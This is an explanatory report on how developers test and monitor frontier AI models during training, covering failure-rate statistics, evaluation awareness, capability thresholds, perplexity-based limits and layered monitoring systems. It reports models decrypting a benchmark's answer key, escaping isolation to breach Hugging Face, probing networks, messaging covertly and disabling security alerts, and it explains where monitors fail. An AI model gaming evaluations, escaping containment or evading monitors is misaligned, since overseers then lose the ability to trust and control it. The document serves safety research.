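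The grader can also make mistakes. It is often another language model, because people can't read thousands of long logs. If it misses 20% of real failures, then finding none in 3,000 separate tasks gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.125% instead of 0.1%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a way to account for grader errors when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. The evaluator first estimates how often the grader catches real failures and how often it flags answers that aren't failures, then adjusts the pass mark accordingly. This limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model, but calibrating the grader takes a reasonable number of real failures, which may be hard to find when the behaviour is rare.

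### From the test to the full run

A test with no failures can still miss behaviour that causes harm at scale. If the model takes a serious action, such as deleting a customer's data, once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 3,000 tasks has only about a 3% chance of showing it. The full RL run of 2 million tasks would contain about 20 cases.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict rare harmful answers from small tests. A query can be dangerous even if the model happened to answer it safely, because the model might give a harmful answer twice if asked 1,000 times. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*.

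1. Take a few hundred queries and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line. In a deployment with $n$ queries, the riskiest one should lie near the point where the share is $1/n$.

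The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. In tests of whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts of the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The extreme value method also did better on most measures in tests of misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although these tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

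The increase from 3,000 test tasks to 2 million is nearly 700-fold, within the range the study covered. The invented developer could therefore learn whether a serious action is likely to appear somewhere in the run, which it can't learn from its clean test alone. But an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is too rough to show whether a rate is above or below 1 in 1,000. The method also needs many attempts at each task, which takes little compute for a one-line question but a lot for a task that takes a model an hour. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated attempts by calculating the probability of a specific piece of text, which is hard to do for a long series of tool actions.

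A larger worry is that the method assumes the test queries are the same kind as the real ones. Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt. The 3/n bound and nearly every other calculation in this area rely on the same assumption.

### When a model does less in a test than it could

A test of dangerous abilities can fail to draw out what a model can do, which is called *under-elicitation*. If a model doesn't break into a test server, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it a bad prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and connections to tools, so later users may find abilities that the developer missed.

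Adding more test tasks does not fix under-elicitation. If the prompt is bad, running 30,000 tasks will show very precisely how the model performs with that prompt, but the result will still underestimate what the model can do.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them records of both and asking questions about which was which. An earlier study had picked five questions that worked well for one model and used them for all the others. When Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, they found that the old set had been close to the best for one model but had noticeably underrated some others, and nobody could have known beforehand which ones.

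*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a problem for anyone who runs tests. The researchers scored the twelve models in the study by the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies did best. This shows that models can spot a test when asked, but not that they usually think about whether they are in one while working.

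Some models can recognise when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was answering hard research questions from a public benchmark. After an honest search failed, it worked out that it was in an evaluation, identified which one and decrypted the answer key. Across 1,266 questions, it did this successfully twice and tried but failed another 16 times.

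Training seems to make models mention tests more often. Heidari and colleagues write that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that such remarks increased considerably after RL aimed only at capabilities. Li and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rose from 20% to 80% during training. If this pattern is general, a developer's tests become less trustworthy late in an RL run, when the model is most capable.

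These figures count only what models write down. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a model that researchers trained to add a certain kind of note to its computer code in tests but not in real use. Researchers have used this model to study unstated awareness by finding cases where it adds the notes without having written anything about a test.

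Even counting the written remarks is hard, because the result can depend on how the grader is told to score them. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the outputs of several versions of an open model, Olmo 3, for signs that the model knew it was being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, the grader scored about 3% to 6% of the fully trained versions' outputs above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 57% to 67% of them above zero, and either range could be reported as how often Olmo 3 notices tests.

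Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, and a model may do one without the others. In one study covered by Heidari and colleagues' review, adding or removing remarks about tests made little difference to open models' answers. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiments, also covered by the review, reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, when Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness by altering its internal activity, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave.

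A model that notices it is being tested might behave better, but Li and colleagues point out that it might also behave worse, because it has noticed that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The invented developer therefore can't tell whether its measured rate is too low or too high, so it can't rely on a tighter limit to compensate. At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test so often, according to an account by Anthropic that Heidari and colleagues cite.

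### How far better measurement can help

Developers still have to make decisions at checkpoints, and of the several ways to get more out of imperfect tests, comparing the new model with an earlier one is probably the most useful. If staff give both models the same tasks, under the same settings and with the same grader, many of the test's faults affect both results equally. Kaplan argues that even a biased grader can detect a change, as long as its biases stay the same and at least part of the change is of a kind it can detect. Miller adds that comparing the models question by question reduces statistical noise, by a third in one of his examples, without any extra testing.

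METR took this approach with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already judged that modest improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks, so it mainly had to show that the new model was a modest improvement, which is much easier than showing from scratch that a model is safe.

Kaplan also tests the same model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed, much as a laboratory technician weighs the same object twice before using a scale. In his tests of whether models seek extra resources, the difference was typically about 3 percentage points. The smallest real change he could reliably detect was also about 3 points in the best case, with 180 questions, and between 6.5 and 11 points in other cases. This is precise enough to show that a model has become markedly more self-interested, but 3 points is 30 per 1,000, which is thirty times the hypothetical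 developer's limit of 1 per 1,000.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one also relies on the earlier model having been acceptable. Each model in a series could be worse than the last by too little for any single comparison to detect. If the new model is better at recognising tests, its improved score may reflect that instead of better behaviour.

Tests built from real usage address a different weakness by using tasks that people actually set, which is a clear improvement on made-up tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, and OpenAI replays records of real Codex work for a similar reason. But a replay stops being realistic as soon as the new model does something the old one didn't, because the recorded tool responses no longer fit. Old records also can't cover new uses. When the invented developer first gives its model access to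 internal systems, the only relevant records come from weaker models.

Even real data may not look real to a model. One common technique is to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. The model family that wrote the original conversation still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. They recommend using conversations from the new model's own family where possible, and developers with earlier products can usually do this.

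Several independent measures can help show whether a test measures the property it is named for. Different tests of the same construct should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other constructs (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses both criteria to decide whether a group of benchmarks measures one ability. The hypothetical developer could search the logs for forbidden commands, have people review a sample of tasks, and plant fake passwords that no legitimate task requires. If all three methods found more failures in one snapshot than another, the developer would have good reason to believe the result.

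Different measures of a model's behaviour have to be independent. Three tests in the same simulated office will all miss whatever the office leaves out, and three AI graders of the same kind will probably overlook similar things. Averaging the results can also hide an important one. In Kaplan's preliminary test, which covered seven aspects of alignment, the overall score didn't change even though two of the aspects clearly did.

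Evidence from inside the model is in principle the most promising of these approaches, because it doesn't rely on what the model says. Researchers can look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with a trait, then track how strongly the pattern appears. In Kaplan's medical experiment, the internal readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, while the standard test, which looked at answers with reasoning switched on, showed nothing unusual until the share reached 90%. However, Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, and turning reasoning off was also enough to reveal the change in the model's answers. A simpler behavioural test, repeated with reasoning off, would therefore have given much the same warning.

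Results on evaluation awareness are less encouraging. In all six open models that Heidari and colleagues studied, internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones with accuracy well above chance. But it barely predicted which outputs would mention a test, and for most of the models it predicted this no better than a randomly chosen pattern of activity. The internal signal and the written remarks seem to track different things, and it isn't clear which matters more for behaviour.

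Internal readings also have no natural units. Kaplan expressed his readings as a percentage of the shift in a model that he had trained entirely on harmful advice. That makes sense for comparing his own models, but it can't be converted into failures per 1,000 tasks. The invented developer has the weights, so it could take such readings at every snapshot. Before relying on them, it would have to show that they rise and fall with the rate of unauthorised actions in models where it had already measured that rate some other way.

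## Setting the limits that a model must meet

Developers can set limits for what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work. They usually need all three, because a model that can hack into a bank is much less worrying if it never tries to, or if a monitor reliably catches it.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a limit on capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets it if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold does not cover whether the model would do any of this unprompted. On 1 September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

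The invented developer's target of fewer than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks limits what a model tends to do. In a real example, OpenAI now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training", and it held back GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. As worded, that requirement has no number, so outsiders can't tell how much bad behaviour would make a model fail it.

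Limits on safeguards are often easier to state. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If alerts took two hours, the safeguard would miss that target however well the model behaved.

### Tying safeguards to risk

Risk managers use the term *key risk indicator* for a measurement that rises with the danger, such as a model's score on hacking tests. A *key control indicator*, such as the share of planted attacks that a monitor catches, measures how well a safeguard works. Once the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set value before work continues.

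Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or development.

The invented developer could write such a rule for its full RL run. Suppose the run has $N$ tasks, the model tries to break out of its sealed environment in a share $a$ of them, a share $s$ of those attempts succeed, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of the successful ones before they do harm. The expected number of harmful break-outs is

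$$E = N \times a \times s \times (1-c)$$

In an invented example with 2 million tasks, 1 attempt per 100,000 tasks, a success rate of 5% and a monitor that catches 90%, $E$ is 0.1, or about one harmful break-out in ten such runs. If a later snapshot succeeds in half of its attempts, $E$ rises to 1, and the developer needs a monitor that catches 99% to bring it back to 0.1. The developer might therefore set a rule that once the success rate in practice break-outs passes 5%, the run may continue only if the monitor catches at least 99% of planted break-outs. If the success rate later passed 50%, a monitor that catches 99% would no longer keep $E$ to 0.1.

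The calculation treats the four numbers as independent, but they probably aren't. A model that is better at breaking out may also be better at hiding from the monitor, so $c$ could fall when the developer needs it to rise. OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The developer should therefore measure the monitor again with each stronger snapshot.

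A rule like this also depends on an accurate risk indicator. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all RL training of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security, this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The new rule is less precise than a finely tuned threshold, but a single wrong capability estimate is less likely to make it fail.

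### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds.

| Developer | What it measures | How often | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, at two levels, High and Critical | Before release, with a safety review before each new stage | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
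| Anthropic | Among other risks, help with known (CB-1) or novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons | With major new models, plus a risk report every 3 to 6 months | CB-1: filters on dangerous answers and tighter security for the weights. CB-2: stronger protection, some of it only recommended to the industry as a whole |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels for misuse, automated AI research and, more tentatively, misalignment | Regularly, with an alert threshold for each set of early-warning tests | Alert threshold: a response plan. Critical level: security and deployment safeguards, and a safety case before external release |

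OpenAI describes its limits in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* has the High and Critical thresholds, while the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, has Tiers 1 to 3. For cyberattacks, Tier 3 closely matches the Critical threshold, and Tier 2 covers a model that removes the bottlenecks to running attacks at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

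Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, every model could look like a small step, and the industry could become much more dangerous without anyone crossing the limit.

In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a model reaches Tier 3 partly by being stealthy enough that monitoring it and its written reasoning can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. A better monitor could therefore move the same model below Tier 3. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement. It also hasn't finished working out how to assess harmful manipulation.

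According to Constantin, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the old thresholds to classify Astra. It doesn't appear to have published the new version by the end of November.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers a model that could help more expert groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage. CB-1 resembles Anthropic's older threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger these protections, in May 2025, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's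 *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

Obsolete criticized the release of Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next safety level, along with "warning sign evaluations" for it, before training a model that needed ASL-3. At the release, Anthropic's policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated. Developers do have to revise limits as they learn more. But the main reason to set a limit early is that nobody yet knows which model it will restrict, so a looser version should probably apply only to models whose training hasn't started.

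Of the three, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts the most emphasis on early warning. Its alert threshold is a test result suggesting that a model may reach a critical capability level before the company next runs the tests. The framework doesn't give a general formula for setting this threshold, but one is easy to derive for a capability that grows steadily.

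### How early the alert has to come

Suppose a capability doubles every $T$ months and the developer tests it every $d$ months. Once a test result reaches the alert level $A$, the developer needs $r$ months to prepare the safeguards that the limit $L$ requires.

1. In the worst case, a test comes out just below $A$, so the developer does nothing.
2. By the next test, $d$ months later, the capability has grown to $A \times 2^{d/T}$. The developer now sees the problem and starts work.
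3. When the safeguards are ready, another $r$ months later, the capability has grown to $A \times 2^{(d+r)/T}$.

This last value must not exceed $L$, which gives

$$A = L \times 2^{-(d+r)/T}$$

If the capability doubles every 4 months, and both the test interval and the preparation time are 2 months, the alert level is half the limit. For example, if the limit were a time horizon of 40 hours, preparation would start when a model reached 20 hours.

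| Situation (illustrative) | Alert level as a share of the limit |
|---|---|
| $T = 4$, $d = 2$, $r = 2$ | 50% |
| The same, but tests every two weeks ($d = 0.5$) | 65% |
| The same, but preparation takes 6 months | 25% |
| The same, but capability doubles every 2 months | 25% |
| The same, but training stops during preparation | 71% |

In the last row, the developer holds the run as soon as a test reaches the alert level, so the capability grows only between tests and $r$ drops out of the formula. The hold has to cover anything else that could make the model more capable, including new tools.

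The formula only works for a measure that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon. A score of 60% on a hacking benchmark can't double. The formula also assumes that the test measures capability accurately and produces results immediately. If results take a month, the developer should add that month to $r$. If the model's real capability might be 1.5 times what the test shows, the alert level in the main example falls from half the limit to a third. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

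A sudden jump in capability undermines these assumptions the most. Suppose a model tests at 45% of the limit, below the alert level, and a week later a new training method triples its capability. The model is now at 135% of the limit, preparation hasn't started, and the developer may not notice for almost two months. The developer could allow for a threefold jump by lowering the alert level to a sixth of the limit, but nobody knows how large the next jump will be, and many models would already be past that level.

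It makes more sense to test whenever a change could cause a jump in capabilities. In the first version of its framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. These assessments could catch a jump that a compute-based schedule would miss.

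The rate of unauthorised actions has no steady doubling time, so the invented developer can't use the formula for its main target. It could instead set an alert level of 0.5 per 1,000 tasks and start looking for causes when the rate reaches it. This earlier warning requires more testing, because showing that the rate is below 0.5 per 1,000 takes about 6,000 tasks without an unauthorised action instead of 3,000.

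### When a test is inconclusive

Sometimes a test can't show which side of the limit a model is on, and the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the hypothetical test with 2 failures in 3,000 tasks, the observed rate was below the limit but the plausible range extended above it. This model passes if the developer may proceed unless someone shows that the model is over the limit, but fails if the developer has to show that it is under.

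In at least some cases, OpenAI has treated a model as crossing a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that the model had, even without direct evidence. Astra is the clearest example. Help Net Security reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that the model *might* have Critical cyber capabilities and extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI made the formal designation 25 days later, after further tests. Had it waited until then to extend monitoring, staff could have used the model with tools for those weeks without it.

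OpenAI applies similar reasoning to individual alerts. When the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to build better tests, because a weak test can't rule out danger. If a model instead passes unless a test shows danger, a weak test benefits the developer because it rarely shows any.

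It also holds back models that are safe. Suppose the invented model's true rate is 0.5 per 1,000, half the limit. With 3,000 tasks, the model passes only if it has no failures, and the chance of that is about 22%. With 10,000 tasks, the developer can accept up to 4 failures, and the chance of passing rises to about 44%. The model would still fail more often than not, and the developer would have to pay for much more testing or build a considerably safer model.

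The problem is worse for capabilities, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model can't do something. OpenAI uses cheaper tests partly to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also considers expert attempts to misuse the model and more expensive outside evaluations. As models improve, they will pass more of the cheaper tests, and eventually those tests may rule out a threshold for almost no new models.

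For that situation, Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests a developer could in principle run and use for important decisions. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, but failing one would be much better evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Developers could then design cheaper tests so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the hard one too.

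The burden should also depend on what the developer wants to do next. If a result is inconclusive, a short run with simulated tools may be reasonable, since the developer can stop it and it can do little harm outside the simulation. Publishing the weights on the same evidence would be reckless. OpenAI has moved towards putting the burden on the developer even for training, with its proposed safety documentation for frontier RL runs. Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before training or internal deployment. That requirement alone doesn't settle what happens when the assessment is inconclusive.

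### Perplexity as a shared limit

Individual companies set all of these limits, and a company that stops at its own limit may lose ground to a rival with a looser one. OpenAI says its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers can already track it during pretraining.

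A language model reads text in fragments called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are $t$ tokens, then its perplexity, in the form given by Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p_i\right)$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had given each token a probability of 1/4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, warns against literally interpreting a perplexity of 4 as choosing among four options, since real predictions vary widely from one token to the next.

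OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. GPT‑3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT‑4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT‑3.5, the original ChatGPT model, to 47% for the model that does research mathematics, which seems a small increase for such a large difference in ability.

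Pachocki argues that pretraining creates abilities that nobody designed and later training draws out. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Benchmarks become useless once models answer nearly everything correctly, whereas perplexity has stayed informative since GPT‑2. He also thinks AI systems could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

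OpenAI's follow-up on 30 November added that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. The conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability. In risk management terms, perplexity would be the main key risk indicator and monitorability the key control indicator.

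Neither text proposes a number for the limit, though Pachocki forecasts further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The proposal also doesn't specify exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would check it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

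Laboratories are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total loss (the sum of $-\log p_i$) of 200. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, even though neither model is better. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes avoids this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested such a measure, bits per byte, when he published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test data. Suleyman called this a special case, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

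Bits per byte still wouldn't make the test data neutral. A model trained mainly on code will probably predict OpenAI's codebase better than one trained mainly on prose. A shared limit would need a shared test set, and someone would have to keep it secret so that no company could train on it.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5.2, released almost three years apart, although models improved enormously in that time through post-training and reasoning. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT‑4 would have allowed all of that progress and might even have encouraged it, because a company near the limit could have spent its money on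 RL instead.

The same graph shows how hard setting an alert level would be. Log-perplexity falls instead of doubling, so if it falls by $v$ a month, the alert level is $L + v(d+r)$. With an invented limit of 0.70, a fall of 0.01 a month and the same four months as before, preparation would start at 0.74. But a developer that had estimated $v$ from GPT‑4 to GPT‑5.2 would have got a figure close to zero and put the alert level almost at the limit. By GPT‑6.2 the score had made what thezvi calls a huge leap. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

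A developer could still use perplexity as one trigger among several. If it improved sharply, the developer would rerun its dangerous-capability tests before going further, even without knowing which new abilities to expect. OpenAI also wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. To cover what perplexity misses, at least one of those evaluations has to test the finished model with its tools and as much reasoning time as users will be able to give it.

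## Monitoring a model between checkpoints

A test on a saved snapshot measures the model at that moment, but the RL run keeps changing the model afterwards. Suppose the invented developer tests a snapshot after every 100,000 of the run's 2 million tasks (all its figures in this section are invented too). If the rate of unauthorised actions rises to 5 per 1,000 tasks just after a test, the model could take about 500 unauthorised actions before the next test. So the developer also needs to examine the model's work on the tasks during the run.

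OpenAI found a rise of this kind only in hindsight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how staff reviewed old training records with monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the July breach, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings. Agents that should have been working alone also exchanged more and more messages. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company now tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour during an RL run and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

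A model deployed internally keeps getting new kinds of work, even if its weights stay the same. One of OpenAI's agents disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages also covered monitoring notifications. Developers would probably not have thought to test for that beforehand.

### What a monitoring plan has to settle

Before the run starts, the developer should write down what it will watch, what will do the watching, how often, who gets the alert and how fast. The invented developer's plan might look like this:

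| | Full RL run | First internal use with tools |
|---|---|---|
| What to watch | Written reasoning, tool actions, and any traffic leaving the sealed environment | The same, plus changes to code, tests and permissions |
| What does the watching | A reviewer model, and a program that reads network logs | The same |
| How often | After each task, and every 10 minutes during long ones | The same |
| Who gets the alert | The security engineer on call and the head of the training team | The security engineer on call and the employee who set the task |
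| How fast | Within 15 minutes of the action, day or night | The same |

The row on who gets the alert matters because a warning sign needs to reach someone who can stop the work. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and evaluations resumed after repairs. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

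The developer also has to specify when the time limit starts. OpenAI's 30-minute alert target starts when its monitoring system raises a concern, so it doesn't include the time before the system checks the activity. The invented plan counts from the action itself, which is stricter and more useful because harm can occur before the next check.

The model must not be able to alter the records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for RL training, which recommend storing transcripts where nobody can edit them, for instance in write-once storage. It also makes sense to check the monitor. If the plan covers every session, someone should regularly compare the number of sessions the model ran with the number the monitor read.

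### A thousand false alarms

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the invented model completes 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor has 95% recall, meaning that it flags 95% of the harmful sessions, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. With $N$ sessions, $h$ harmful ones, recall $c$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alerts that are real is

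$$\frac{hc}{hc + (N-h)f} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts and 9 or 10 true ones. If each alert takes a person 20 minutes to check, checking them all takes about 340 hours, roughly 99% of it spent on harmless sessions. People who do this for long will probably start closing alerts without reading them properly.

A second review stage can help a great deal. Suppose a slower, more careful reviewer examines every session the first monitor flags, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alerts.

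| Set-up | False alerts reaching people | True alerts reaching people | Share that are real | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| With a second stage that passes on 2% of false alerts | 20 | 8.6 | 30% | 1.4 |
| With a second stage that passes on 20% of false alerts | 200 | 8.6 | 4% | 1.4 |

In the middle row, people have about 29 alerts to check, which takes less than 10 hours. The second stage can also be thorough, because it examines only about 1,010 of the million sessions. Even if it costs 100 times as much per session as the first stage, it adds only about 10% to the first stage's cost. However, adding it means missing one more harmful session per million, because each stage can dismiss some true alerts, and later stages can't recover them. This is a reason to tune the first stage to flag too much.

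The last row shows what happens if the two stages tend to make the same mistakes. The second stage receives only sessions that the first stage flagged as suspicious. If the second-stage reviewer uses a similar model and reads the same text, it will flag many of them for the same reasons. A reviewer with different evidence, such as network logs, has a better chance of telling harmless sessions from harmful ones.

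One rough public figure for a real alert load comes from Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026), which reports that an earlier OpenAI system had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months by March 2026. About 1,000 sessions led to moderate alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert of the highest severity. A small team could handle that load of about seven alerts a day. But a low count is reassuring only if the monitor's recall is high, and recall can't be determined from an alert count.

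### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system. The system has four automated layers, each more expensive than the last, followed by people.

1. *Activation probes.* When a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for worrying patterns in them. Probes are cheap enough for OpenAI to run them on every token the model generates. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that they don't flag.
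2. *A reviewer model.* This reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. *An investigating agent.* If the reviewer flags something, this agent can read the full history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. A security investigator looks for cases that may need someone to intervene, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
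4. *Automated investigation.* For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs, other system data and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones also pause the work automatically. According to OpenAI, monitoring took about 20% extra computing power in August, but the amount varies a lot between workloads.

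The random 5% sample is better at finding the probes' blind spots than at catching individual harmful sessions. In the invented example, the first stage misses one harmful session per 2 million sessions, so the sample would catch one of these per 40 million sessions. But if the probes overlooked a type of bad behaviour that occurred in 200 of the million sessions, the sample would contain about 10 examples, which engineers could use to improve the probes.

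OpenAI sends its riskiest work, frontier RL runs and internal use of Codex, straight to the reviewer model without screening it with the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report, adds that OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

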